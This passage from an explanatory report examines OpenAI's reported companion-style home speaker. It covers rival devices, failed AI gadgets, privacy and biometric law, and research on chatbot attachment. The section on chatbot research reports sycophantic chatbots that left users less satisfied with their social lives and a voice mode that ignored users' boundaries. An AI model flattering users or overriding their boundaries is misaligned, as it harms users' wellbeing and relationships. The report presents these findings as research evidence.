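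Later reviews disagree about how much this matters. Aly (2026), in *Google Home Speaker (2026) review*, was the most positive, praising the voice control and the sound for the price. Doud (2026), in *Google Home Speaker Review*, called it "Solid, Dependable, And Slow." Sutrich (2026), in *I upgraded to the new Google Home Speaker for the AI*, kept it for the sound instead. The subscription also annoyed people, and Stuff's *Google's new Home Speaker is fine* (2026) objected that the smartest feature cost extra.

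Google was still working on basic functions months after launch. In August it improved Spotify, lighting and broadcast controls (Morgan, 2026, *Google upgrades Gemini for Home with better Spotify, lighting and broadcast controls*). On 30 November Morgan reported that another update had fixed a big problem with the speaker (2026, *Google's latest round of updates just made Gemini easier to talk to*). OpenAI should expect a similar first year, since Google had been selling smart speakers since 2016 and still shipped one that needed this much repair.

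### Apple's HomeView

Apple's long-rumoured home hub, the HomeView, went on sale on 13 November 2026 for $299, close to the likely price of OpenAI's speaker. It has a 7-inch screen and a camera. AppleInsider wrote in January that Siri's weaknesses had repeatedly delayed the device. The new assistant, Siri AI, runs on Google's Gemini technology and launched on the HomeView as a beta (Herrera, 2026, *Apple's new home devices are a bet on its upgraded Siri*).

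Reviewers like the hardware of Apple's HomeView much more than they like Siri. Gizchina's *Apple HomeView Has a Great Screen and Weak Siri* (2026) collected the complaints. The journalist Joanna Stern found that Siri failed at home tasks with several steps. It did not unlock her front door even though the HomeView had recognised her face, and it once said it had no camera. Apple told her that a December update should fix this. In a comparison with Alexa+ and Gemini, Siri answered a question about an Audrey Hepburn film set in Rome with a list of Christmas movies. Siri also gave vaguer answers whenever the owner's iPhone was out of range.

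Siri AI did worse than Google's own Gemini in that comparison, even though it is built on Gemini. Apple may be using a smaller model, but much of the trouble is probably in the connections between the model and the locks, cameras and accounts it has to operate. Those connections also explain why long tasks fail so often. If each step works 95% of the time, a five-step task works only 77% of the time. OpenAI's models are better than the model Apple uses, but OpenAI has even less experience operating other companies' devices, such as door locks.

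OpenAI's speaker should have less trouble with memory. ChatGPT stores its memory of a user on OpenAI's servers, so the speaker wouldn't lose access to it when someone takes their phone to work. Face recognition may still be a problem. Gizchina noted that Apple, which built Face ID, warns on its support pages that the HomeView may not recognize its owner in sunglasses.

Tom's Guide's *I tested the Apple HomeView for a week* concluded that it does less than Amazon's displays. Snell is keeping his anyway, mostly because the screen is good, responds quickly and shows him family photographs. TechRadar's reviewer reached for the iPhone less, according to *I spent 8 days with an Apple HomeView in my kitchen*. The first HomePod got similarly mixed reviews eight years earlier. MacRumors' *HomePod Reviews* (2018) recorded that critics praised the sound but found Siri inadequate. Apple discontinued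 that speaker in 2021.

This pattern is bad news for OpenAI. When the assistant disappoints, a Google speaker is still a decent speaker and a HomeView is still a photo frame and control panel. OpenAI's device will have neither a screen nor much bass, and Android Authority guessed in February that sound would not be its main selling point. If people don't like talking to it, they have little reason to keep it plugged in. Amazon is also moving towards displays. The five home devices that Amazon (2026) announced in October include a 16-inch screen, a photo frame and a bedside clock.

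### Two gadgets that people stopped using

Humane, a start-up founded by two former Apple employees with Altman among its investors, began shipping its AI Pin in April 2024. The Pin was a small computer that attached to clothing with a magnet. It had a camera, a microphone and a laser that could project text onto the wearer's palm. Humane presented it as a way to leave the phone behind, and charged $699 plus $24 a month.

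Reviewers found that Humane's AI Pin often took several seconds to answer, got things wrong, grew hot and ran out of battery quickly. Its laser display was hard to read in daylight. Marques Brownlee, probably the most influential gadget reviewer on YouTube, called it the worst product he had ever reviewed. In August 2024 The Verge reported, from internal data, that returns had been outpacing purchases since May. Humane had hoped to ship 100,000 Pins in the first year but had shipped about 10,000, and customers still had only about 7,000 of them. It had also told owners to stop using the charging case because the battery could catch fire. HP bought most of what was left of the company for $116 million in February 2025, and the Pins stopped working ten days later.

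The Rabbit R1, a bright orange handheld with a small screen and a rotating camera, came out in the same month as the Pin. It cost only $199, with no subscription. Rabbit promised a "large action model" that would operate apps for users, so they could order dinner or a taxi by asking. At launch it supported four services and worked poorly with them. The battery lasted a few hours. Android Authority then got the R1's software running on an ordinary Android phone, which made it hard to see why anyone needed a separate device.

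About 100,000 people bought the Rabbit R1. In September 2024, Rabbit's founder, Jesse Lyu, told Fast Company that around 5,000 people were using it at any given time. Rabbit kept the device running and released a redesigned operating system a year later, but the R1 never reached a mass market.

The R1 sold about ten times as well as the Pin, so price matters for getting a device into people's homes, but the R1's lower price didn't keep people using it. OpenAI is far more famous than Rabbit was and has Ive's name to help sell the speaker, so strong sales in the first weeks would prove little. A better measure would be how many owners still talk to the speaker six months later.

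Other companies are still trying wearable AI. In October, Amazon (2026) launched two more devices from Bee, its brand for gadgets that turn conversations into summaries and to-do lists. One of them attaches to the back of a phone.

### The one that sold

Meta's glasses, made with the Ray-Ban maker EssilorLuxottica, have outsold every other AI gadget by a wide margin. They have a camera, speakers and microphones in a fairly normal frame. EssilorLuxottica sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025, compared with about 2 million in 2023 and 2024 combined.

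Meta's Ray-Ban glasses also failed at first. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Meta had sold about 300,000 of the first version, Ray-Ban Stories, and that fewer than a tenth were in active use. The second version had a better camera, better sound and, after a few months, a much better assistant. The assistant may not be why it did better. Plenty of people would have bought a pair of Ray-Bans anyway, and the glasses are useful without the assistant. Their owner can take photographs while holding a baby, play music and handle calls, and can still wear them as sunglasses if the battery dies.

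Social acceptance of the glasses is less settled, because a camera on someone's face bothers other people. The familiar frames probably help mainly by making the camera less noticeable. The sales also haven't made Meta's hardware profitable. The division that makes the glasses lost about $19 billion in 2025, though that figure also covers virtual-reality headsets and long-term research.

### Which of these problems would follow the speaker home?

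Several problems that ruined earlier AI gadgets matter much less for a device on a kitchen counter. Axios therefore made a slightly misleading comparison in January when it described OpenAI's device as a test of whether AI hardware can succeed after years of unpopular gadgets.

| Problem | Where it did most damage | Would it affect OpenAI's speaker? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow answers | AI Pin, Google's speaker | Yes. GPT-Live can reply at once, but hard questions still take time |
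| Mistakes | Alexa+, HomeView, AI Pin | Yes, and they matter more with ovens and purchases than with trivia |
| Too few connected services | R1 | Yes. OpenAI starts with no smart-home partners that anyone has reported |
| Battery and heat | AI Pin, R1 | Little while it is plugged in, more if owners carry it around or the camera runs constantly |
| A phone does the same job | AI Pin, R1 | Partly |
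| Price | AI Pin | Yes, since Google's speaker costs about a third as much |
| Embarrassment or objections in public | AI Pin, camera glasses | Hardly at all in public, though relatives and guests may object |

The phone is the hardest of these to judge. The Pin and the R1 had to compete with a phone in the same pocket, but at home the phone may be in another room or its owner's hands may be busy. Gianmaria Visconti, who runs Alexa in the Asia-Pacific region, argued at the Japanese event that most AI products make people take out a phone and open an app, which doesn't suit everybody in a household. Amazon has an obvious interest in that argument, but it holds for small children and many older people. It applies less to the busy professionals OpenAI reportedly has in mind, who are the most likely to have a phone within reach with ChatGPT already on it.

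Carrying the speaker around would also lose some of the advantage of a home device. A plugged-in speaker doesn't run out of power, and it stays in one place, so people know where to talk. A portable one needs charging, and at some point its battery will be dead when someone wants to ask it a question.

### A better Alexa, or something new?

Wallace (2026) summed up the sceptical reaction in a headline that begins *OpenAI's first device sounds more like an Alexa beater* and goes on to rule out an iPhone killer. Sceptics argue that people have had talking speakers for over a decade and have settled on using them for music, timers and light switches. If that is what people want from a speaker, a much smarter one adds little to what they already own.

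The opposite argument is that people settled on those uses because nothing else worked. Someone whose complicated questions keep failing will stop asking them, so what people asked Alexa in 2018 may reflect its limits more than what they wanted to ask. A language model can follow a rambling request, remember the previous sentence and explain itself, and GPT-Live can do this without making people wait their turn to speak.

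Giving the same people a better assistant and seeing whether their habits change would settle this. Amazon has been doing roughly that, and conversations on Fire TV have nearly doubled, which supports the optimists' view. But more conversation hasn't yet led to more hardware sales. IDC expected speaker shipments to fall again in 2026, the year Alexa+ and Gemini reached ordinary homes.

Mohit Agrawal, research director at the market research firm Counterpoint, thinks this will change. He told Herrera that most speakers in homes are cheap devices that can't run AI themselves and are "ripe for replacement." It seems doubtful that owners need to replace them, since, as IDC's Ubrani pointed out, old speakers get new features through the cloud. Agrawal may still be right that the market is open, since a household disappointed with its old speaker has no strong loyalty to it.

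OpenAI's speaker would also depend on access to other companies' systems. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant from its store, as Constantin reported, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has been dismissive of outside shopping agents. If Amazon blocks OpenAI too, then unlike Amazon's own Echo, a speaker that can recognise its owner's face and pay for things may be unable to buy them from the store where many Americans would want to use it.

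Nobody seems to have published a good survey of how many people would pay $300 or more for a speaker like this. The nearest evidence is a 2025 CNET survey about phones, in which only 11% of American smartphone owners gave AI features as a reason to upgrade. That is discouraging, but the respondents were considering features added to a phone they would have bought anyway, and most of them could use ChatGPT on their old one.

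OpenAI doesn't need most people to want the speaker, though. Selling 1.3 million a year might pay for its hardware team, leaving aside the cost of running the voice. That is about 2% of the smart speakers and displays that IDC's figures imply for 2026. With ChatGPT's audience, OpenAI could plausibly sell that many in the first year just to people who are curious. Selling as many in the second year would be much harder if the first owners had gone back to their phones.

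## What would the speaker record at home, and what limits does the law set?

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not seem to have published any privacy terms for the speaker. Its existing policies cover ChatGPT and its other online services, which people usually open on purpose. heise's *AI Devices* relayed that the speaker would be "always-on" and also protect privacy. Built In reported that OpenAI and Ive were struggling to decide how the device should handle private data.

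How much the speaker would record depends on what "always-on" means. Amazon's Echo is always on too, but only to listen for its wake word. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI's First AI Device Could Be a Smart Speaker*, thought OpenAI's concept went further because it relied on continuous awareness of the room rather than spoken commands. If that is right, the speaker would collect far more than an Echo does, much of it from people who weren't talking to it.

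### What each function needs

OpenAI hasn't described where the speaker would process anything, so the last two columns are inferences from ChatGPT, Face ID and the device's small size.

| Data | What it is for | What could stay on the speaker | What would probably leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of rooms and people | Answering questions about objects, judging when to speak | Detecting that somebody is there | Any picture the AI model has to interpret |
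| Nearby conversation | Unprompted suggestions | Wake-word detection, perhaps rough transcription | Everything said to GPT-Live, and more if it follows other talk |
| Face templates | Approving purchases, telling people apart | The template and the comparison | Only the result, if OpenAI copies Face ID |
| Purchases | Ordering and delivery | Almost nothing | Item, price and address, which the shop needs too |
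| Email | Reminders, learning about the owner | Very little | Any message the model reads |
| Habits | Deciding what to suggest | Simple routines, such as a usual bedtime | The written memory that ChatGPT keeps of a user |

Face templates are the easiest data to keep at home, because matching a face takes little computing power and phones already do it. Conversations are the hardest to keep there, because a model like GPT-Live has to run on a server.

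Habits may be the most revealing item, though no sensor records them directly. Suppose the camera records the owner awake at 3 a.m. several nights running, the inbox contains a clinic appointment, and the owner has stopped ordering wine. Each fact is fairly harmless alone, but together they suggest an illness or a pregnancy that the owner may not have mentioned to anyone. Forkast listed health signals among the things the device would handle. No stronger outlet seems to have reported this, but the speaker could end up with health information even if Forkast is wrong.

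### How often do speakers record by mistake?

The best measurements of how often smart speakers wake by mistake are from 2020, so they describe an older generation of devices. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of television to smart speakers in Boston and London. They filmed the speakers' lights, captured their network traffic and excluded every case in which a character said the wake word. They found no evidence of constant recording, but the speakers often woke by mistake. An Echo Dot listening for "Echo" did so 0.4 times an hour on average, and Apple's HomePod 0.38 times. The highest single rate was 0.95 times an hour, for a Google Home Mini during *The West Wing*.

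In a home with the television on for four hours a day, 0.4 false activations an hour comes to almost 600 a year. A tenth of that Echo Dot's activations lasted at least eight seconds, so about 60 a year would be long enough to catch a sentence or two of private conversation. Nearly all of the Echo Dot's activations sent audio to the manufacturer.

People can't easily learn which phrases to avoid, because most false activations recurred in less than a quarter of the runs when Dubois and colleagues repeated their tests. Unclear speech and foreign languages triggered false activations more often, so households that don't speak English would probably have more of them.

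In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) explained part of the mechanism by breaking into the software of a first-generation Echo. The software scored each sound between 0 and 1, and the Echo began streaming audio to Amazon when the score exceeded 0.57. The threshold fell to 0.43 while the Echo was playing music or handling a call. A lower threshold makes it easier to detect the owner's voice over the speaker's own sound, but it also causes more mistaken activations.

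The researchers then played 13 days of television, news and recorded speech to 11 speakers in a soundproof room. "Alexa" had about 100 false triggers, Microsoft's "Cortana" about 200 and "Hey Siri" fewer than ten. The phrase "a lesson" could wake Alexa, and "a city" could wake Siri. Manufacturers had added a second check on their servers, but for most wake words it also accepted about half of the false triggers. Even when the server rejected a false trigger, an Echo had already uploaded a second or two of sound.

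The large difference between Siri and Cortana suggests that careful engineering can prevent most of these mistakes. If OpenAI chooses "Hey Chat", they may be harder to prevent, because the phrase is short and sounds a lot like "Hey, Chad".

*Privacy Implications of Smart Speaker Inadvertent Activations*, an undated study, used 120 hours of video and also found frequent false activations, at rates that varied by brand. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of current speakers running Alexa+, Gemini or Siri AI. Their detectors may well be better than those of 2020. But if OpenAI's speaker follows nearby conversation by design, a better wake-word detector wouldn't stop it from recording what people say to each other.

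People can also end up listening to recordings. In 2019 Bloomberg, The Guardian and the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS revealed that Amazon, Apple and Google used people to review voice clips, as Comparitech recounts. Some leaked Google clips contained addresses.

Amazon has since moved further from local processing. On 28 March 2025 it removed an option to keep voice recordings off its servers, a change Comparitech links to the arrival of generative AI in Alexa. Only a few Echo models had offered the option, and only for American English, so the immediate effect was small. It is still a discouraging precedent, because Amazon has made speakers for more than a decade and decided that a smarter assistant and local voice processing were incompatible.

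### From spoken requests to advertising

Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, tested whether using an Echo changes the adverts its owner sees elsewhere. They set up ten Echos, each with its own Amazon account. Nine had invented owners, each with one interest, such as fashion or pets. For each of these owners, the researchers installed up to 50 Alexa apps and talked to the apps. The tenth Echo was a control that nobody used. The researchers then visited the same websites from each account and recorded how much advertisers bid to show that account an advert.

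Installing the apps made no clear difference, but talking to them did. Six of the nine accounts drew significantly higher bids than the control, and the typical bid was roughly two to five times higher across all nine. The paper's headline figure of 30 times compares the highest bids with the control's average, so it is a poor guide to the usual effect. The researchers also requested data from Amazon and found that the company had inferred advertising interests for three of the nine owners. Amazon had not clearly disclosed this in its policies before the research came out.

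In a later audit, *Echoes of Privacy*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues (2024) ran 1,171 experiments over 20 months and used legal data requests to see which labels each company had attached to new accounts. On Alexa, shopping commands, such as adding a product to a list, always produced the expected label after about eight days, but general questions never did. Siri produced no labels. Google had marked 195 of 200 new accounts as homeowners without children before anybody used them, so its profiles were partly guesswork.

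At least in 2024, Amazon profiled people when they shopped but not when they chatted. OpenAI's current practice is broader. In its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated in August, OpenAI says it uses past chats to make adverts more relevant for people on its Free and Go plans who consent. Europeans on those plans can instead choose generic adverts, or a version with no adverts but tighter limits. If OpenAI treated spoken conversations like typed ones, something said in the kitchen could affect the adverts on the owner's phone, even if the speaker itself played none.

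### What OpenAI keeps, and who can get it

In its *US privacy policy* (2026), dated 18 May, OpenAI counts prompts, images, audio, video and data from connected services as user content. It may train its models on that content unless the user opts out. When a user deletes a conversation, OpenAI promises to remove it from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal duties and fraud. If the user had allowed training, OpenAI may also keep content it has already separated from the account and stripped of identifying details. ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of such documents, lists a newer US version effective 10 September, so some details may have changed.

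These controls are in an account's settings, so a dinner guest without an account can't use them. OpenAI already collects some data about people who don't use its services, for example when a user uploads an address book. A camera and microphone in a shared room would make collecting data about such people routine.

A court order can override the deletion promise. In May 2025, federal magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers suing it over copyright wanted them as evidence. OpenAI told users that it had to comply but was challenging the order. Its duty to save new conversations ended that September. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who were not parties to the lawsuit. The district judge upheld her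 decision in January 2026.

Police can also request user data. Forbes reported in October 2025 on what it believed was the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Prosecutors had already sought recordings from a smart speaker, an Amazon Echo, in an Arkansas murder case. Amazon resisted until the defendant agreed to release them in 2017. An Echo normally stores only audio that follows its wake word. A speaker that stored hours of household conversation would give a detective, a divorce lawyer or a hacker much more information.

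### Faces and voices under American law

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 sets the strictest American rules on face recognition. It covers voiceprints and scans of face geometry, but not ordinary photographs. Before a company collects either, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a signed release. It must delete the data once that purpose has ended or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

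People can sue under this law without proving harm, and can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since 2024, each person can recover only once, rather than for every scan. Total payouts can still be very large. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over its photo-tagging feature.

For a rough estimate of what OpenAI could owe, suppose it sold 1.3 million speakers in the United States. Based on population, about 50,000 would be in Illinois. If each one unlawfully scanned five visitors, 250,000 people could claim $1,000 each, or $250 million in total. That is more than the $195 million OpenAI would earn from selling all 1.3 million speakers at a margin of $150 each.

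Storing templates on the device would reduce this risk considerably. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court rejected a claim against Apple over Face ID and its fingerprint reader, because users kept the data on their own devices and could delete it. Companies that recognise faces on their servers have been more cautious. Neither Google's Nest cameras nor Amazon's Ring offers familiar-face recognition in Illinois, and OpenAI may also withhold the feature there. Texas requires notice and consent too, but only its attorney general can sue. Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle such a suit.

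If the speaker also used a voiceprint to check that the person in view was the one placing the order, OpenAI would need consent for a second kind of biometric data.

Federal law generally allows recording a conversation if one person in it consents. California, Florida, Washington and several other states require everyone's consent, at least for private conversations. In California, someone recorded illegally can sue for $5,000 per violation.

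An owner who talks to the speaker consents to being recorded. But if the owner is upstairs while two guests talk in the kitchen, neither guest may have consented, so a recording could break even the lenient federal rule. OpenAI would have two main defences. These laws usually require intent, which is hard to show when a device mishears its wake word, and courts sometimes infer consent when people keep talking after learning of a recording. OpenAI could not call a recording accidental if the speaker were designed to follow conversations. In 2025 Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle claims that Siri had recorded private conversations after false activations, though it denied wrongdoing.

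### Children's recordings

OpenAI says its services are not for children under 13, and that users under 18 need a parent's permission. Those rules are easier to enforce on a website than on a device in a family kitchen, where a six-year-old can just start talking to it.

The main federal law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. It applies to services aimed at children under 13, and to general services whose operators actually know they are collecting a particular child's data. A company covered by the law must notify a parent and get verifiable consent, for instance through a credit card or a signed form. Photographs, video and recordings of a child's voice count as personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, added face templates and voiceprints to the list in 2025.

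A company may use a recording of a child to answer a specific request without a parent's consent if it deletes the audio immediately and uses it for nothing else. This exception could cover a basic smart speaker, but not one that remembers conversations and builds up a picture of the household.

In May 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default and of failing to delete everything when parents asked. According to the complaint, Amazon sometimes erased the audio but kept the written transcript. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles. Amazon denied breaking the law but paid $25 million, and had to delete certain data and stop using it to train its algorithms.

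On the same day, the FTC announced a $5.8 million settlement with Ring over allegations that employees and contractors could watch customers' private videos. One employee had viewed thousands of recordings of women in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. OpenAI's speaker would combine the sensors involved in both cases.

OpenAI would have trouble arguing that it didn't know children were present, especially if the speaker works well. If it can recognise household members and learn their routines, it will probably detect that one of them goes to primary school.

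### Europe's rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats biometric data as a special category when a company uses it to identify someone. This includes a template made from a photograph to recognise someone, but not the photograph alone. For a consumer device, the company would in practice need the person's explicit consent. The regulation exempts families' purely household activities, but the exemption doesn't cover the company that supplies the device and processes the data. Fines can reach 4% of a company's global turnover.

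The EU's AI Act imposes duties on testing, documentation and human oversight for high-risk biometric uses. Its list of these uses leaves out verification, which means checking that someone is who they claim to be, so paying by face would probably be exempt from these duties. The list includes remote biometric identification, which can cover picking out people at a distance without their active involvement. Recognising whoever walks into the kitchen might therefore be covered, though no regulator seems to have ruled on a device like this one.

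The Act also bans inferring emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It permits this in homes, but treats such systems as high-risk and requires their users to tell the people exposed to them. A speaker that used someone's face or voice to judge whether they were having a bad day could fall under those rules.

### A purchase with visitors in the room

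Ana lives in Chicago and asks her speaker to reorder coffee. Her friend Ben is at the table with his seven-year-old daughter. The speaker takes a picture to check that Ana is the buyer, and all three faces are in it.

The software could then find the face nearest the camera, make a template of it and ignore the others. Or it could make templates of all three faces, compare each with Ana's and discard the two that don't match. The table shows whose consent OpenAI would need in the second case if it processed the templates on its servers. It also covers the same scene in Berlin.

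| Person | In Chicago | In Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Signs a release for her face template when she sets up the feature | Gives explicit consent to the template |
| Ben | Signs a release for his template, and agrees to any recording of his private conversation | Gives explicit consent to the template, and gets notice of any recording |
| Ben's daughter | Ben signs for her template, and gives verified consent if OpenAI knows she is under 13 | Ben gives explicit consent for her |

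Ana can't give any of these consents for Ben or his daughter. She owns the speaker and accepted OpenAI's terms, but she isn't the girl's parent. Visitors don't normally sign a release when they come over, so in practice OpenAI would have to avoid scanning them at all.

OpenAI might not need Ben's release in Chicago. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for Meta against a man who had never used Facebook. Facebook had computed a numerical "face signature" from photographs his friends uploaded and used it to look for matches. The judges held that Illinois law didn't cover the signature because it couldn't identify him. OpenAI could make the same argument about a template that it discards within a second. The argument would be much weaker if the speaker stored the template to greet Ben next time.

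European regulators take a stricter view. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, used the similar example of a hotel that scans arriving guests to spot VIPs who have agreed to it in its guidelines on video devices. The board concluded that the hotel would also need consent from every other guest it scanned, because the system has to process their faces to rule them out. Ben and his daughter are in the same position as the other guests.

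If Ana had to pick up the speaker before paying, the software could ignore every face except the one filling the picture. This would help here as well as with accuracy.

Ana is at risk too, since the speaker might say the wrong thing in front of Ben. *Alexa, Do Not Say That in Front of my Boss!* (Warin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 944 people in Germany and Singapore about such situations. It warns that smart speakers can breach social boundaries because they are bad at reasoning about who is present. If the speaker answered Ana's order by reminding her of a payment she had missed, Ben would learn about her finances even though no data had leaked to a company.

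### Do the usual safeguards work?

The most common safeguard is an indicator light, which OpenAI's speaker will reportedly have. In 2020, Schönherr and colleagues found that the light correctly showed when each speaker they tested was uploading audio, except for Xiaomi's, which seemed to send some audio with its light off.

However, people don't always notice indicator lights. In a 2015 experiment at Berkeley, Rebecca Portnoff and colleagues found that fewer than half of the participants noticed a webcam's light come on while they were using the computer, and almost none did while doing something else. People would also learn very little from a light on a device that is always listening, because the light would always be on.

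Altman seems to understand how guests might feel. According to TechRadar, he has said that he finds it uncomfortable to talk to people wearing camera glasses. The same article reports that Australia's online safety regulator has asked makers of such glasses for recording lights that nobody can disable, and for automatic blurring of faces when people haven't given informed consent. Blurring would suit a speaker that only needs to see what is on the counter, but it would have to happen on the device, before a picture leaves the house.

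A sliding shutter over the lens is more reliable than an indicator light because it blocks the camera's view no matter what the software does. Amazon puts shutters on many of its Echo Show displays. But a shutter doesn't affect the microphones, and closing it would disable purchases authorized by facial recognition and much of the speaker's ability to judge when to interrupt. Nobody has reported whether OpenAI's design includes a shutter.

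Owners also have to use these controls. In a 2018 interview study, Josephine Lau and colleagues found that American smart speaker owners rarely pressed the mute button, partly because they had to walk over to the device to unmute it. *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (2025), a study of homes in Saudi Arabia, notes that users often are not confident that privacy controls work. Unplugging the speaker is the only control that anybody can verify, but OpenAI's device will have a battery, so unplugging it may not turn it off.

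Local processing offers the strongest protection, since OpenAI can't lose, sell or hand over data it never received. It suits face templates well and could handle simple jobs such as detecting that someone is in the room. For conversation, OpenAI could probably do no more than transcribe speech on the device and send only the text. That would keep tone of voice and background sounds at home, but it would sacrifice much of what makes GPT-Live better than older assistants.

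Deletion is the weakest of these safeguards because owners have to trust the company to carry it out. The FTC's complaint against Amazon and the order in the Times case both involved data kept after users asked to delete it. Short, automatic limits on storage would help more than a delete button. If OpenAI erased audio and pictures within minutes unless the owner chose to save them, a later court order could reach only what was left. Deleting a recording also doesn't undo any training OpenAI has already done with it, so an owner who wants to keep household conversations out of future models has to opt out before those conversations take place.

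## How might a device built to seem alive affect its users?

Bloomberg's sources said in July that OpenAI wants the speaker to be a humanlike companion. *OpenAI's first device will reportedly be a 'humanlike' rechargeable speaker* (Moon, 2026) summarised the goal as ChatGPT in physical form, and PYMNTS headlined the same news *OpenAI Plans Portable Smart Speaker With Personality*. OpenAI wants the speaker's moving parts to support this goal by making it seem alive.

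Ive has described his aims differently. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Legendary Apple designer Jony Ive wants to fix our relationship*, reported that he wanted devices to bring more joy and less anxiety, and hoped they would ease the problems with concentration and patience that phones have caused. Altman has promised calm, and Ive has called the products "just tools". A companion such as a cat can be calming, but people also worry about their cats and miss them when they are away, which they don't do with a tool like a kettle.

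No independent researcher has tested the speaker, so the best evidence comes from trials of chatbots on phones and computers. On average, the chatbots had small effects on loneliness and mood. They produced attachment more easily, and some people kept wanting to use the chatbot while enjoying it less. Giving a device a body and having it start conversations would probably strengthen attachment, but few controlled experiments have tested either feature for longer than a single session.

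### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In the best-known trial, researchers from MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished.

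By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely on average, but they also socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it caused either change. People who used it for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and scored higher on emotional dependence, a scale that includes distress at being apart from the chatbot. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, because participants chose how long to talk and people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more.

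After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people using either the engaging or the neutral voice were less lonely and less dependent than people using text. This is only partly reassuring for a speaker, because the adjustment leaves out the extra time people spent with the engaging voice, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. The advantages of voice also faded among heavy users. A neutral voice doesn't look like an easy remedy, since its heavy users socialised less than heavy users of text.

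A smaller result is relevant to a device that starts conversations. An automated classifier flagged 14% of the engaging voice's messages as ignoring the user's boundaries, compared with 3% for text. Fang and colleagues suspected this was because the older voice mode cut people off, and GPT-Live may do that less often.

In the companion analysis, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran classifiers over more than 3 million real conversations to look for signs of emotion, such as pet names or requests for support. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of voice, most rarely or never showed a given sign, while a few showed one in more than half of their conversations. In a survey with 4,076 replies, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend.

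The two studies' findings on voice seem to conflict. In a preliminary sample of real conversations, most of the emotional signs appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text. In the trial, text conversations were more emotional than voice ones. The most likely explanation is that people who want a personal chat choose voice, while the trial assigned it at random. A speaker sold as a companion would attract many of the same people, so its owners could be more prone to attachment than the average participant in the trial.

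### Friendlier chatbots, flattering chatbots and no chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing what Bloomberg described. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, along one direction to make five versions, which ranged from cold and formal to acting very eager for a relationship. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

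In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Yet the friendlier versions made people an average of 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and more interested in having an AI companion in future. The friendlier versions had no detectable effect on loneliness, anxiety, depression or general wellbeing.

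About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early signal of dependency. For every 23 people given a friendly version rather than a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern. The pattern is far from addiction. A less expected result was that moderate friendliness produced the most attachment, while the most effusive version put people off. A moderately friendly speaker might therefore retain users better than an effusive one.

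A second group of 1,506 people had only one conversation. Comparing them with the main group gave no sign that a month of emotional conversations improved emotional health. But Kirk and colleagues did not assign people to the groups at random, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

Flattery may separately make users less satisfied with their social lives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies. In one, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot over three weeks, or used no chatbot. The flattered group ended up less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale, although they spent as much time with other people. When 500 other people tried all three chatbots, 55% preferred the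 flattering one. A company that tuned its speaker to please owners in short tests would probably make it more flattering.

Most people use ChatGPT for practical tasks, and Bloomberg's sources say the speaker is for busy people. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. They also saw more people in person, and some said they had asked family or colleagues things they would normally ask an AI.

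The effect is small, and people in the two-week group knew they were giving something up, which may have influenced their answers. Dropout was also uneven, with 86% of the two-week group finishing but only 74% of the other. Still, the mechanism is believable, and it applies to a kitchen speaker, since someone who asks the speaker how long to roast a chicken doesn't ring their mother to find out.

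Other trials found little harm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared three weeks of chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, with playing word games, and found no significant difference in people's social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, in a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming. But with 183 participants, the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues measured. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less human contact and, through that, to lower wellbeing, but lonely people may be more likely to seek out AI companions in the first place.

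### What ElliQ's 95% means

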